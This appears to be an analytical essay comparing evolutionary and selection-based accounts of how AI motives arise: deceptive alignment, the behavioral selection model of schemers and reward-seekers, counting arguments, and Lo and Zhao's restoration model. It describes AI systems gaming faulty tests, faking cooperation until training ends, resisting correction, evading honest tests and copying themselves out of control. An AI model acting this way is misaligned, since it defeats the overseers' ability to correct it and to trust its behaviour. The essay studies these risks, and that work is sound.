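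Boudry and Friederich also argued in their original paper that a system that hides its selfishness from breeders must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is an argument against a schemer that foresees how people will select it, but not against functional deception like that of Ofria's digital organisms, which had no motives. Boudry and Friederich require a Darwinian story to show deception building up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. They knew of no good reason to expect that, and the July reply doesn't give one.

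### How near open selection is

Everyone in the exchange wants to prevent AI systems from reproducing freely, although Boudry thinks some will probably do so eventually, by accident or because someone wants them to. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which models broke into computers and made unauthorized copies there. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power that prolonged the burning of fossil fuels, and for the suspension of a Covid vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused. But he takes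 seriously a narrower rule limited to catastrophic and irreversible risks, so the two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests.

The copying experiments show that models can copy themselves, which open selection would require, but not that a population of them varies, competes and persists outside anyone's control. Boudry takes too much comfort from the long history of blind selection behind dangerous organisms such as the coronavirus, because software that copied itself once an hour would pass through a thousand generations in six weeks. A reader of his essay defended his view better by noting that feral dogs, which descend from animals that people bred, remain friendlier than wolves, so escaped AI might also start out fairly docile. How long it stayed docile would depend on what helped it spread.

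Boudry doubts that escaped systems would destroy humanity, because parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely wipe out their prey. In a footnote he admits that humans drove many large mammals to extinction, but he sets this exception aside because those animals could not match human intelligence, whereas escaped AIs would face well-behaved AIs working for people. That defense holds only if the well-behaved systems are as capable as the escaped ones and are really loyal to people, which is what the breeding was supposed to guarantee.

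### What a breeder can see

In the July reply, Müller and colleagues also argue that evaluation of complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", or based on outward behavior, and that such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If users then give it ten million tasks, it will fail about a hundred times. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure beforehand, the developer would need about 300,000 tests that resemble real use.

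Boudry concedes that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that breeders worked this way for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He and Friederich acknowledge in their paper that the method sometimes went wrong, as when potato varieties turned poisonous. The precedent is less reassuring for AI, because an AI system might be harmless only while someone is inspecting it. A potato's toxicity doesn't depend on being inspected, and a grower who finds a poisonous variety can discard it.

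Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Boudry counts AI systems' obedience, and even their sycophancy, as signs that domestication is working, but a breeder who rewards pleasing behavior may get flattery instead of good will. Ofria's experiment showed that human control over copying, the remedy both sides favor, doesn't solve this problem.

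## The view that training cannot tell friendliness from imitation

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about which traits selection rewards. A third view rests on the fact that training scores a system's behavior, not its motives. If a system that wants to help people behaves the same way as one that is only complying for now, both get the same score, and selection favors neither.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with an imaginary robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five runs, and the trainers can correct it only after the first or second. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal and it never goes there again. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the other three. A robot that understands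 this will go to A throughout training, just as a robot that wants to reach A would.

They called this *deceptive alignment* and proposed three conditions for it. The system must have a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, know roughly what its training rewards, and expect the threat of correction to end. Such a system may learn a great deal about what its trainers want without coming to want it. Once it complies fully, its own goal no longer affects its behavior in training, so further training may do little to change that goal.

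### The behavioral selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) turned this argument into a general method. It applies selection to *cognitive patterns*, which are smaller units than variants. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI system that affects what the system does, such as a circuit that makes a robot grab any trash it sees. The pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it. A researcher could estimate this by disabling the pattern and measuring how much the probabilities of different actions change. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training strengthens whatever produced the better-rewarded attempts, so how much influence a pattern gains depends on the consequences of the actions it produces.

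Some patterns are *motivations*, which push the system toward whatever it expects to produce a certain result, even one as modest as closing every bracket in a program. Mallen and Shlegeris use the word to describe behavior, without claiming that the network contains anything like a wish.

To predict which patterns will last, they draw a graph of causes and effects. Their example is a coding agent that works through a series of programming tasks. Its reward for each task is the number of test cases its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that rates the answer. Arrows run from the agent's actions to the test results and the score, from those to the reward, and from the reward to the pattern's influence in *deployment*, when people use the finished system. More arrows run from that influence to the deployed system's effects. Anyone who knows which actions a pattern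 favors can follow the arrows to see whether those actions strengthen it.

Suppose one of ten tests contains a mistake, so a correct program passes only nine. An agent can pass all ten by adding a special case that gives the wrong answer for that test, and can raise its rating by adding comments that make the code look careful. Selection most favors agents that do both, and three kinds of motive lead to this behavior.

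*Fitness-seekers* pursue selection itself, or something that directly causes it, for its own sake. The best-known kind is the reward-seeker, which games the faulty test because that earns a point. *Schemers* pursue something that selection would help them get later. For example, an agent whose long-term goal is to make as many paperclips as possible games the same test because high reward will keep it in use, which will give it chances to make paperclips. The third family, which Mallen and Shlegeris call *kludges*, consists of patchworks of narrower drives with no overall aim. One drive might favor passing whatever tests are present, and another might favor comments that raters like.

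Fitness-seekers, schemers and patchworks can all score perfectly in training and then behave very differently from one another. A fitness-seeker will probably keep doing what training would reward, which makes it somewhat easier to control. A schemer has a reason to seek power, since power helps with almost any long-term goal. Patchworks are the hardest to predict. Some would behave much as they did in training, while others have drives that become dangerous when a new opportunity arises.

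Even in training, the three families' chances of being selected aren't exactly equal. A schemer that saw a better route to its goal than being selected, such as copying itself to another computer, might take it and get caught. Patchworks do badly on unfamiliar tasks for which they have no ready-made drive, so varied training favors motives that apply everywhere. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one drive for each could be enough.

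Which motives are equivalent also depends on what the system can do. An agent that wants a high number in the training log will work hard as long as good work is the only way to raise the number. If it learns to edit the log, it can raise the number without earning any reward.

### Where a cooperative motive stands

A cooperative coding agent tries to write the program its user needs. In the example, it passes nine tests, perhaps mentions that the tenth is wrong, and scores one point less than its rivals. If the tenth test had been correct, the agent would have scored as well as they did. So a cooperative motive is at no disadvantage when the reward matches what the developer wants, but every flaw in the reward puts it at a disadvantage. Mallen and Shlegeris expect such flaws to become harder to avoid as companies train on more difficult tasks.

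Even a slight disadvantage eventually lets imitators take over, and a short formula shows how quickly. Suppose a population contains only cooperative variants and schemers, with fitness *w*<sub>C</sub> and *w*<sub>S</sub>, and that there are *R*<sub>0</sub> cooperative variants for each schemer at the start. After *n* rounds of selection the ratio is

$$R_n = R_0 \left(\frac{w_C}{w_S}\right)^n$$

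If cooperative variants outnumber schemers 99 to 1 at the start but are 1 percent less fit, schemers are the majority after 500 rounds, with about 0.65 cooperative variants for each schemer. Training adjusts a single network rather than a population of variants, so these numbers only illustrate how a slightly flawed reward could overcome a large initial advantage.

In practice, training rarely goes far enough to leave only the fittest motive. A system gets no reward for a cheat it never tries, and Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without having tried some cheats that would have been rewarded. Developers can also repair the tests, or change their instructions to match what the tests reward. In the second method, called inoculation prompting, they might tell the agent during training that special cases are allowed, so that it can earn the extra point without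 disobeying.

A cooperative agent that cares how well people are served after training might even game the faulty test, to keep training from replacing its values with worse ones. It would then be as fit as a schemer, for the same reason. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the odder example of a system that seeks high reward to help its developers get raises. Mallen would still worry about a well-meaning agent that games its training, because it is resisting correction and its trainers couldn't easily tell it from an agent with bad aims.

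### Counting the possible motives

When different motives earn equal reward, something other than reward must determine which one training produces. One proposal is that training will produce the most numerous kind. A system that wants to be helpful, or wants reward, needs a fairly specific goal to score well. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because nearly all such goals give it the same reason to comply. So there are many more possible schemers than other high scorers, and training seems likely to produce a schemer.

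Carlsmith, who set out this counting argument in detail, accepts only a loose form of it. He thinks that because a model could end up a schemer in many ways, the possibility deserves substantial weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a system that pursues goals, understands its own situation, and was trained with standard methods.

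Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn general rules. They discuss a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits. Almost all of these ways give nonsense on new problems, yet the trained network generalized. Networks can also fail in this way. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that were nearly perfect on their training data but no better than chance on anything else, and these lay close to the good networks that ordinary training produces.

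Hubinger answered that the argument should instead count the settings of a network's parameters. Many settings can produce the same behavior, and simple behavior usually has more of them. Suppose a program has room for 100 bits, and that a general rule takes 20 bits to write while memorizing the training data takes 90. The leftover bits can take any value, so 2<sup>80</sup> programs follow the rule and only 2<sup>10</sup> memorize the data. With this count, the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize. But Hubinger conceded that nobody understands real networks well enough to count how many settings would produce a schemer.

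*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) explains the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox, a puzzle about drawing a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is one third if you pick the chord's two endpoints at random. It is one half if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it perpendicular to the radius, and one quarter if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the selection procedure, which for AI is training.

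One commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any procedure, unless someone built them in. The post's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could build something as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produced legs. Selection can make a trait common even if few of the possibilities have it. The example is a good answer to the counting argument, but it doesn't show that training favors friendliness.

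Belrose and Pope estimate the chance that schemers arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Refuting one reason to expect schemers doesn't justify an estimate that low, so they also need a positive argument that schemers are unlikely. They further argue that goals are only a way of summarizing behavior. The philosopher Jerry Fodor worried that natural selection couldn't favor frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same food. Belrose and Pope think this doesn't matter as long as the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. That is reasonable for a frog in its pond but less reassuring for AI systems, because people keep giving them tasks unlike those in training. Systems that behaved alike in training may behave differently on those tasks, just as two frogs that both catch flies may respond differently to black pellets.

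A little extra training can sometimes separate two motives that had led to the same behavior. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always there. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, because running right and collecting the coin then earned different scores. A schemer that understood the game would have collected the coin in those levels too, so it would have scored the same as an agent that wanted the coin.

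### Simplicity and extra reasoning

Simplicity might favor schemers, since training could give them whichever long-term goal takes the fewest parameters. Carlsmith doubts that this would save many parameters. Any capable system already needs concepts such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so its goal only has to point to one of them. By his rough calculation, even storing a concept like honesty from scratch would take at most a millionth of a very large network's parameters.

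A schemer's extra reasoning is probably the larger factor. It has to work out that compliance serves its goal, and keep checking whether it's time to stop complying. If the first part alone takes ten steps out of 10,000, it uses a thousandth of the system's thinking. Nobody knows how to convert steps into parameters, so the comparison is loose, but on balance it suggests schemers are at a disadvantage. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the extra reasoning could be trivial on a hard task, where solving the problem takes nearly all the effort.

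In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen adds that a schemer has a rule to stop seeking reward whenever something else would serve its goal better, but may never use that rule in training. Training might remove the unused rule, leaving a system that simply seeks reward. This is some reason to worry less about schemers but very little reason to expect cooperation, because a reward-seeker also imitates friendliness. Pressure for speed may favor patchworks of narrow habits even more, because following a narrow habit takes less thought than any plan.

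A commenter on the behavioral selection model asked whether speed is a tie-breaker, since schemers are less fit, not tied, if slow reasoning lowers a system's reward. Mallen agreed in part, but noted that a network's limited depth can rule out long chains of reasoning whatever the reward.

Motives may affect performance in other ways too. Carlsmith imagines two men who apply to work on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob is an animal rights advocate who wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because it horrifies him. If an AI system's goals and skills are mixed together in the same way, a schemer may perform worse than a system that likes its task, and selection would favor the sincere system. But such selection can also work against compassion, as it does against Bob. Sincerity helps a system score well only at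 the work it is sincere about, so a company that rewards ruthless selling will get the best results from a sincerely ruthless agent.

### What the system learned first

Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict large amounts of human writing, and some developers also train it on descriptions of the character they want it to have. This gives certain motives a head start. Mallen and Shlegeris think this earlier training still strongly influences how current models behave, and that a cooperative motive could benefit if the model has a clear description of it and has learned to imitate people who would act on it. They expect the head start to matter less as companies do more reinforcement learning. One commenter considered shaping a model's character directly the most promising method available, and thought it fit poorly into Mallen and Shlegeris's framework. Mallen replied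 that much of this training uses reinforcement learning, and that the framework's graph can include other kinds of selection.

Until a system knows it is in training, it can't comply as a strategy, so training will penalize a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward. Carlsmith therefore expects early training to leave a system fairly close to the goal its developers reward. Suppose they reward it for collecting gold coins, but it has learned to want any round gold object. Teaching it to want only gold coins may take a smaller change than making it want round gold objects for all time and leaving it to discover that it should comply. Gradient descent also works in tiny steps that each have to improve the reward, and a partly developed scheme may not do so. Carlsmith doesn't find this decisive, because so many goals could motivate scheming that one of them might require an even smaller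 change.

According to Hubinger and colleagues, training changes what a system wants while the system is learning what its trainers want. If the system learns enough to comply perfectly before its goal has changed, the old goal may survive. They thought this might well happen, because gradient descent changes the system only slightly after each mistake, and because a correction might improve the system's planning instead of its goal.

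Early accidents could matter too. An agent that loses reward a few times for cheating clumsily may never try the subtle version that would have earned reward. Mallen and Shlegeris admit that if training depends heavily on such accidents, their graph won't help much to predict motives.

### Honest tests and reflection

Developers can try to tell motives apart by creating situations in which they lead to different actions. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer a system full control over its own training inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker that believes them should do so. An *influence-seeker*, a fitness-seeker that wants to remain in use rather than collect reward, should refuse, because accepting might get it withdrawn. A schemer has the same reason to refuse.

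The test can therefore expose reward-seekers but miss more patient imitators, which remain mixed in with any cooperative systems. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen warns that developers who repeatedly train against such warning signs may end up with influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that have learned not to believe the offer. Developers could avoid this by not training on their best tests, but then they might keep finding misaligned models while their competitors moved ahead.

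The behavioral selection model also leaves out reflection. A system that can think about its own motives may revise them in ways that no reward favored. Oliver Habryka raised this when the model was published, and in 2026 Mallen agreed that reflection was the most important omission and might be the dominant cause of AI motivations. Mallen also compared AI systems with people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors, and expects culture to matter for AI once systems have better memories and communicate more with one another. Reflection could turn a harmless mix of inconsistent motives into a consistent and dangerous set of aims, or it could lead a mostly cooperative system to give up its bad habits, and nobody has shown which is more likely.

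The obedience that Boudry counts as a sign of successful domestication is therefore weak evidence of friendliness, since a capable schemer would also obey in training. Pessimists make a similar mistake when they see an agent game a faulty test and conclude that it is scheming. The cheating is evidence against a purely cooperative motive, but a mix of habits with no long-term aim would explain it as well as scheming would. Selection on behavior gives no reason to expect one motive over another that produces the same behavior. Anyone who expects friendliness or deception has to argue that training was more likely to produce that motive in the first place, or find a situation where it leads to different behavior than the alternatives.

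## The view that cooperation wins when its benefits return to the cooperator

Cooperative behavior can spread, whatever its motive, if cooperators do better than defectors. In a population that mixes at random, they do worse. Suppose each cooperator gives up *c* so that someone else gains a larger amount *b*, and defectors give nothing. Everyone is equally likely to receive help, but only cooperators give anything up, so defectors leave more offspring and eventually take over. Biologists have identified several circumstances that can reverse this result, most of them under a simple condition.

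Biologists call the condition for kin selection, *rb* > *c*, Hamilton's rule. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines the relatedness *r* as the probability that a gene sampled from the helper is identical by descent to the recipient's, meaning that both copies came from the same ancestor. Because *r* is one half for full brothers and one eighth for cousins, a gene for dying to save others neither gains nor loses copies on average when each death saves two brothers or eight cousins.

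Direct reciprocity can work when the probability that the same two individuals will meet again exceeds *c*/*b*. If help costs 1 and is worth 4 to the recipient, that probability must be above 25 percent. A strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, can then resist invasion by defectors. But García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, point out that constant defection is stable too, so the outcome depends on where the population starts. Unconditional cooperators can also replace tit for tat by chance, since they do equally well until defectors arrive and exploit them.

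In indirect reciprocity, people help those with a reputation for helping others. This can sustain cooperation if the probability of knowing someone's reputation exceeds *c*/*b*. Language-model agents have not been good at indirect reciprocity. *CoopEval* (2026) found that repeated play sustained cooperation much better than reputation did, and that agents shown reputations cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

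Cooperators can also survive in clusters if individuals interact only with their neighbors and the ratio of benefit to cost, *b*/*c*, exceeds the average number of neighbors. Groups of cooperators may also grow and split faster than groups of defectors. In a simple model of competition between groups, cooperation spreads if *b*/*c* exceeds one plus the maximum group size divided by the number of groups. With ten groups of up to twenty members, the benefit must be more than three times the cost.

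Partner choice lets individuals leave a bad partner for a better one, and it can sustain cooperation even when rejecting a partner reduces the chooser's chance of interacting at all. In simulations described in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, cooperation stayed at about 80 percent when each rejection halved that chance, and at 72 percent when each rejection cut it to a tenth. However, according to *Game theory in biology*, switching can also help cheats, which can exploit one partner after another. Better detection of cheats or a penalty for switching can prevent this.

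Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, argue that partner choice explains far more cooperation in nature than repeated games between fixed pairs do. One of their examples is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which feeds luminous bacteria whose light hides its silhouette from below. The squid expels 90 to 95 percent of the bacteria every day and eliminates those that stay dark, so the bacteria benefit from producing light.

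### What the mechanisms have in common

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, trace all of these mechanisms to *assortment*, the tendency of help to reach those who carry the cooperative trait. They show this with a game in which each cooperator pays *c* to produce a benefit *b*, which its group of *N* members divides equally. Let *e*<sub>C</sub> be the average number of other cooperators in a cooperator's group and *e*<sub>D</sub> the average number in a defector's group. Cooperation spreads when

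$$e_C - e_D > \frac{cN}{b} - 1$$

Suppose a cooperator in a group of four gives up 1 point to produce 2 points, which all four members share equally. It gets back only half a point from its own contribution, so to outscore a defector it must have, on average, over one more cooperator among its three companions than the defector has. If groups form at random, cooperators and defectors have the same average number of cooperative companions, and cooperation declines.

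The inequality can be rearranged into Hamilton's rule, with *r* now measuring how much more help a cooperator receives than a defector. The helpers don't have to be related or even belong to the same species, so whether AI systems could evolve to help people depends on whether the systems that help get more back than those that don't.

### Restoration after a shared failure

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this idea to AI lineages. In its model, a lineage is made up of many instances that share an inherited policy, and each instance is a fixed amount of computing power. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, in which each instance takes one of two actions. It either puts everything it earns into making more instances (the *self-directed* action) or spends a fraction *c* of its earnings on a service to people, such as public health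 work (the *aligned* action). Lineages differ in how often their instances take the aligned action, which Lo and Zhao call the aligned share.

In an ordinary generation, self-directed instances leave more successors than aligned ones. But each generation has a probability *p* of a shock that hits every instance at once, such as a failure of shared weights, a power shortage or a coordinated shutdown. Instances then need someone to restore them. People restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The targeting accuracy *s* runs from 0.5, where people treat the two alike, to 1, where they make no mistakes. Human restoration gives an instance *h*<sub>H</sub> successors, and the lineage's own repair capacity gives every instance *h*<sub>A</sub>, whether or not people help.

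People may also reward instances in ordinary generations, with the same accuracy. The reward *B* is a fraction of what a self-directed instance normally produces. The difference between the two probabilities of receiving help is *r* = 2*s* − 1, which plays the same role as Fletcher and Doebeli's *r*. When

$$rB \geq c$$

selection favors lineages that always take the aligned action. The extra reward covers the cost of alignment in ordinary times, and aligned instances also do better after a shock. If alignment costs 20 percent of an instance's resources, the reward must be about 21 percent of normal output at *s* = 0.98, or 33 percent at *s* = 0.80.

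Some alignment can survive even without rewards because it protects a lineage against shocks. Suppose a self-directed instance leaves 1.5 successors in an ordinary generation, and alignment reduces that number by 20 percent. After a shock, the lineage can't restore itself, so people restore aligned instances with 98 percent accuracy, and each restored instance leaves one successor. Over nine ordinary generations, a lineage that is always self-directed grows 38-fold, but it loses 98 percent of its instances in one shock, ending at 0.77 times its original size. An always-aligned lineage ends at 5.1 times its original size. A lineage whose instances take the aligned action 48 percent of the time does best, ending at 7.5 times.

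When *B* = 0 and *s* is above 0.5, the aligned share that selection favors is

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - \frac{(1-p)(1-s)}{r} - \frac{(1-p)(h_A/h_H)}{r}$$

with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. The first term is the value of alignment as insurance, which rises with the frequency of shocks and falls with the cost of alignment. The second subtracts the help that reaches self-directed instances by mistake. The third subtracts the lineage's ability to repair itself, measured against what people can do for it.

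With shocks in one generation out of ten (*p* = 0.10) and *c* = 0.20, the first term is 0.5. At *s* = 0.98, mistaken help subtracts 0.02, leaving a share of 0.48. At *s* = 0.80, it subtracts 0.30, leaving 0.20. If people are 98 percent accurate but the lineage can restore itself half as well as people can, the share falls to 0.01.

Even a small reward has a large effect. In the first of these cases, a reward of 10 percent of normal output would be less than half of what full alignment requires. Yet by Lo and Zhao's general formula, it raises the share from 0.48 to about 0.94. Payment for good service in ordinary times may therefore matter more than loyalty after rare disasters. But if *s* measures how well people recognize systems that serve the buyer, selection favors serving the buyer, even when this harms other people.

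### Benefits that every lineage shares

Lo and Zhao show that even if AI systems depend on a prosperous human population, selection doesn't necessarily favor systems that keep people prosperous. If people restore and reward all instances alike, *s* is 0.5, *r* is zero, and the favored share is zero, however much the AI population needs people.

Suppose an aligned lineage and its rival start at the same size, and the aligned lineage spends 20 percent of its resources on public health. Healthier people build more data centers, which raises the output of both lineages by 30 percent. The aligned lineage grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 and its rival by 1.30. The aligned lineage's work leaves both better off, but its share of the total falls from 50 to 44 percent and will keep falling. In the Price equation, the shared benefit raises average fitness, but the covariance between alignment and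 fitness stays negative. For alignment to spread, people have to direct part of the benefit back to the lineage that produced it.

### How the incentive erodes

A lineage gains less from earning human help as it becomes better at restoring itself. With *p* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.20, even perfect targeting supports no alignment once a lineage can restore itself about 56 percent as well as people can. When shocks are rarer and alignment is less burdensome, at *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.10, that threshold is only about 20 percent.

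Lo and Zhao also let lineages spend resources on their own repair capacity. At *s* = 0.98 and *c* = 0.20, a unit of resources spent on serving people brings 4.8 times *h*<sub>H</sub> in extra restoration during a shock. Once a unit spent on self-repair brings more than that, selection favors self-repair and the aligned share drops straight to zero. A modest improvement in backup technology could therefore change behavior a lot, with little warning.

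Growth alone can have the same result. If people have a fixed capacity for restoring AI systems, each instance receives less of it as the AI population grows, while the lineage's own capacity per instance stays the same. If self-directed instances can keep multiplying without human help, the population eventually grows so large that alignment disappears for good. This applies to repairs that use up labor or hardware, but not to a software patch that fixes every copy at once.

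People may also stop evaluating AI systems, because evaluation takes effort and those who skip it still benefit from the good behavior that other people's evaluations encourage. Lo and Zhao model this as competition between two inherited human types: evaluators, who target their help, and people who help indiscriminately. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the evaluators die out and AI alignment disappears too. If evaluators keep some of the benefit for themselves, evaluation can survive, but only when enough people already do it, because a few evaluators produce too little alignment to make their effort worthwhile.

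The genetic version of this argument is hard to take literally, because people can change how they treat AI systems within weeks and a government can tax everyone to pay for evaluation. But the free-rider problem can arise without genetic inheritance. A company that tests agents thoroughly before renewing a contract pays for all the testing, and its competitors can wait to see which agents it keeps.

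Direct human control over copying can make selection favor aligned AI systems while that control lasts. Afterward, the direction of selection depends on how people treat AI systems. If people give no rewards and restore systems indiscriminately, shocks are rare, and alignment lowers fitness by 5 percent, the size of a fully aligned lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value after fifty AI generations. Lo and Zhao count between 25 and 120 AI generations to one human generation, so this could happen within a human lifetime.

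The decline is much slower if people keep favoring aligned systems. In three simulated cases of this kind, the average aligned share was at least 0.87 over the first human generation after control ended, but the long-run values were 0.48, 0.38 and 0.20. Good behavior soon after people give up control is therefore weak evidence that it will last. The populations typically took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to approach those values, which is at least 150 years if a generation lasts three months. By then, the technology and the human response would probably have changed many times.

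### How much alignment people need

The share of aligned activity that is best for an AI lineage may still be too low for the people it affects. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects increase with the number of AI systems per person. If the two kinds of activity are equally powerful and AI activity comes to outweigh everything else that affects population growth, more than half of AI activity must be aligned for the human population to keep growing.

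In one set of simulations, with *p* = 0.10 and *c* = 0.20, the required share is 0.32. If the lineage can't restore itself, selection favors some alignment when targeting accuracy exceeds about 74 percent, and enough to reach the required share when it exceeds about 86 percent. At 98 percent accuracy, the share falls below 0.32 once the lineage can restore itself 17 percent as well as people can, and alignment disappears once it can do so about half as well. If the share stays too low and the AI population can outgrow people without their help, the human population in the model shrinks toward zero.

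Luck can decide the outcome when human numbers and AI behavior affect each other. Lo and Zhao show two simulations with identical starting conditions, including AI systems that can partly restore themselves. People went on to thrive in the simulation where five shocks struck during the first human generation, but declined in the one where only one struck. The additional shocks slowed the growth of AI while the human population grew, and with it the capacity to restore AI systems. In 52 percent of 1,000 such runs, the aligned share rose above the required level within ten human generations.

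In the model, AI systems that can't restore themselves at all can't drive the human population to zero, because every shock becomes deadlier for AI as the human population shrinks. Hammerstein and Noë describe a similar mutual dependence between bullhorn acacias and the ants that defend them. The ants have lost the ability to digest sucrose and rely on the tree's unusual nectar, while the tree's leaves no longer contain the alkaloids that other acacias use against herbivores. But dependence doesn't guarantee good treatment. In one simulation with fully dependent AI and 80 percent targeting accuracy, the aligned share was 0.20. The human population fell until the AI population collapsed. Human numbers then recovered, and the AI population started growing again.

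To see how demanding their conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 random combinations of parameters from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favored enough alignment in 2.4 percent of them. A reward of 20 percent of normal output raised that share to 36 percent. Lo and Zhao stress that these percentages aren't probabilities of survival, because nobody has measured the parameters. The comparison still supports the earlier point that steady rewards help more than insurance alone.

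### What the model assumes about AI systems

The insurance argument requires a lineage's instances to choose independently, so that some are aligned when a shock comes and others are not. Lo and Zhao consider this most plausible for copies deployed separately. But copies of one model often respond similarly to the same situation, so independence is a stronger assumption for AI than for most organisms.

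They also consider the case where all the instances in a lineage take the same action in each generation. Mixing then has no benefit, and selection favors either full alignment or none. In the three worked cases without rewards, the shares change from 0.48, 0.20 and 0.01 to 1, 0 and 0. With this coordination, a highly dependent lineage would become fully aligned under accurate targeting. But at 98 percent accuracy, alignment would disappear once the lineage could restore itself about 13 percent as well as people can. When instances act independently, that threshold is 51 percent.

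Lo and Zhao also assume that each lineage inherits a fixed probability of taking the aligned action. They acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection and adapt to it, or influence the institutions that evaluate them. A system that could predict shocks, for example, might serve people only when it expected to need them. Lo and Zhao also define alignment only by behavior, so even a lineage that is fully aligned in their sense might lack a cooperative disposition.

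The results also depend on which strategies the model includes. García and Traulsen show that a common model of repeated games overstates cooperation because it leaves out some of the ways a player could respond to its opponent's last move. Lo and Zhao's restoration model leaves out imitators, which they treat in a separate model of penalties. Suppose an imitator spends 5 percent of its resources on looking aligned, a truly aligned variant spends 20 percent on being aligned, and people restore both equally often. The imitator does as well as the aligned variant after a shock and better in every other generation. As imitators spread, people's accuracy falls, and so does the incentive for real alignment.

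Legumes face this problem with the soil bacteria that supply them with nitrogen. According to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*, bacteria that provide no nitrogen can acquire the signals needed to enter a plant's roots, so the plant must also be able to assess the service it receives and punish cheats. The bacteria can divide within hours, while the plant takes months or years to reproduce, so new forms of cheating are much more likely to appear than new defenses. People can change their tests for AI systems faster than a plant can evolve, but they too would have to judge those systems by the service the systems deliver.

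## How well the selector can tell real from faked cooperation

The four positions first disagree about what a selector can detect. Boudry expects people to notice deceitful systems and stop breeding from them, whereas Hendrycks expects such systems to pass whatever tests people set. Lo and Zhao's restoration model represents the selector's ability to tell real from faked cooperation as the targeting accuracy *s*, and without it cooperation gives a lineage no advantage. Real tests catch some faked cooperation but miss some, so the outcome depends heavily on what an imperfect test selects for.

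### Choosing the best of a hundred

Suppose a developer tests 100 variants for friendliness and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the variant's genuine friendliness, *G*, and its appearance, *A*, which covers everything else that makes it look friendly, such as a warm tone. *G* and *A* are independent, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

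*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the expected best of *N* normal draws as their standard deviation times a number that grows very slowly with *N* and is about 2.5 for 100 draws. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winner's expected score is about 3.5. *G* and *A* vary equally, so each contributes half of that, or about 1.8. If the developer could see *G* directly, the winner's expected *G* would be about 2.5.

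If appearance varies twice as much as friendliness, the variance of the scores (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 4 = 5, and *G* accounts for only a fifth of it. The winner's expected score is 5.6, made up of *G* = 1.1 and *A* = 4.5. The winner is less friendly than the average variant about one time in nine, compared with one time in a hundred when the spreads are equal. Selection still raises *G* on average, so a test that mostly measures appearance is better than choosing at random.

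*G* can fall only if friendliness and a friendly appearance conflict. An assistant that cares about a user's health might mention their drinking and lose points for it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give the share of a very high score that comes from the goal when both parts are normal:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,A)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(A)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,A)}$$

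The proof covers goals that vary more than the error, which here is appearance, and in that case the share is always positive. When appearance varies more, the same formula gives a negative share if the covariance is below −Var(*G*), or equivalently if the correlation is below −SD(*G*)/SD(*A*). This can't happen when the two standard deviations are equal. If appearance's standard deviation is twice as large, the correlation has to be below −0.5. At −0.8, the winner's expected values are *G* = −1.1 and *A* = 4.5, so the developer would have done better to choose at random.

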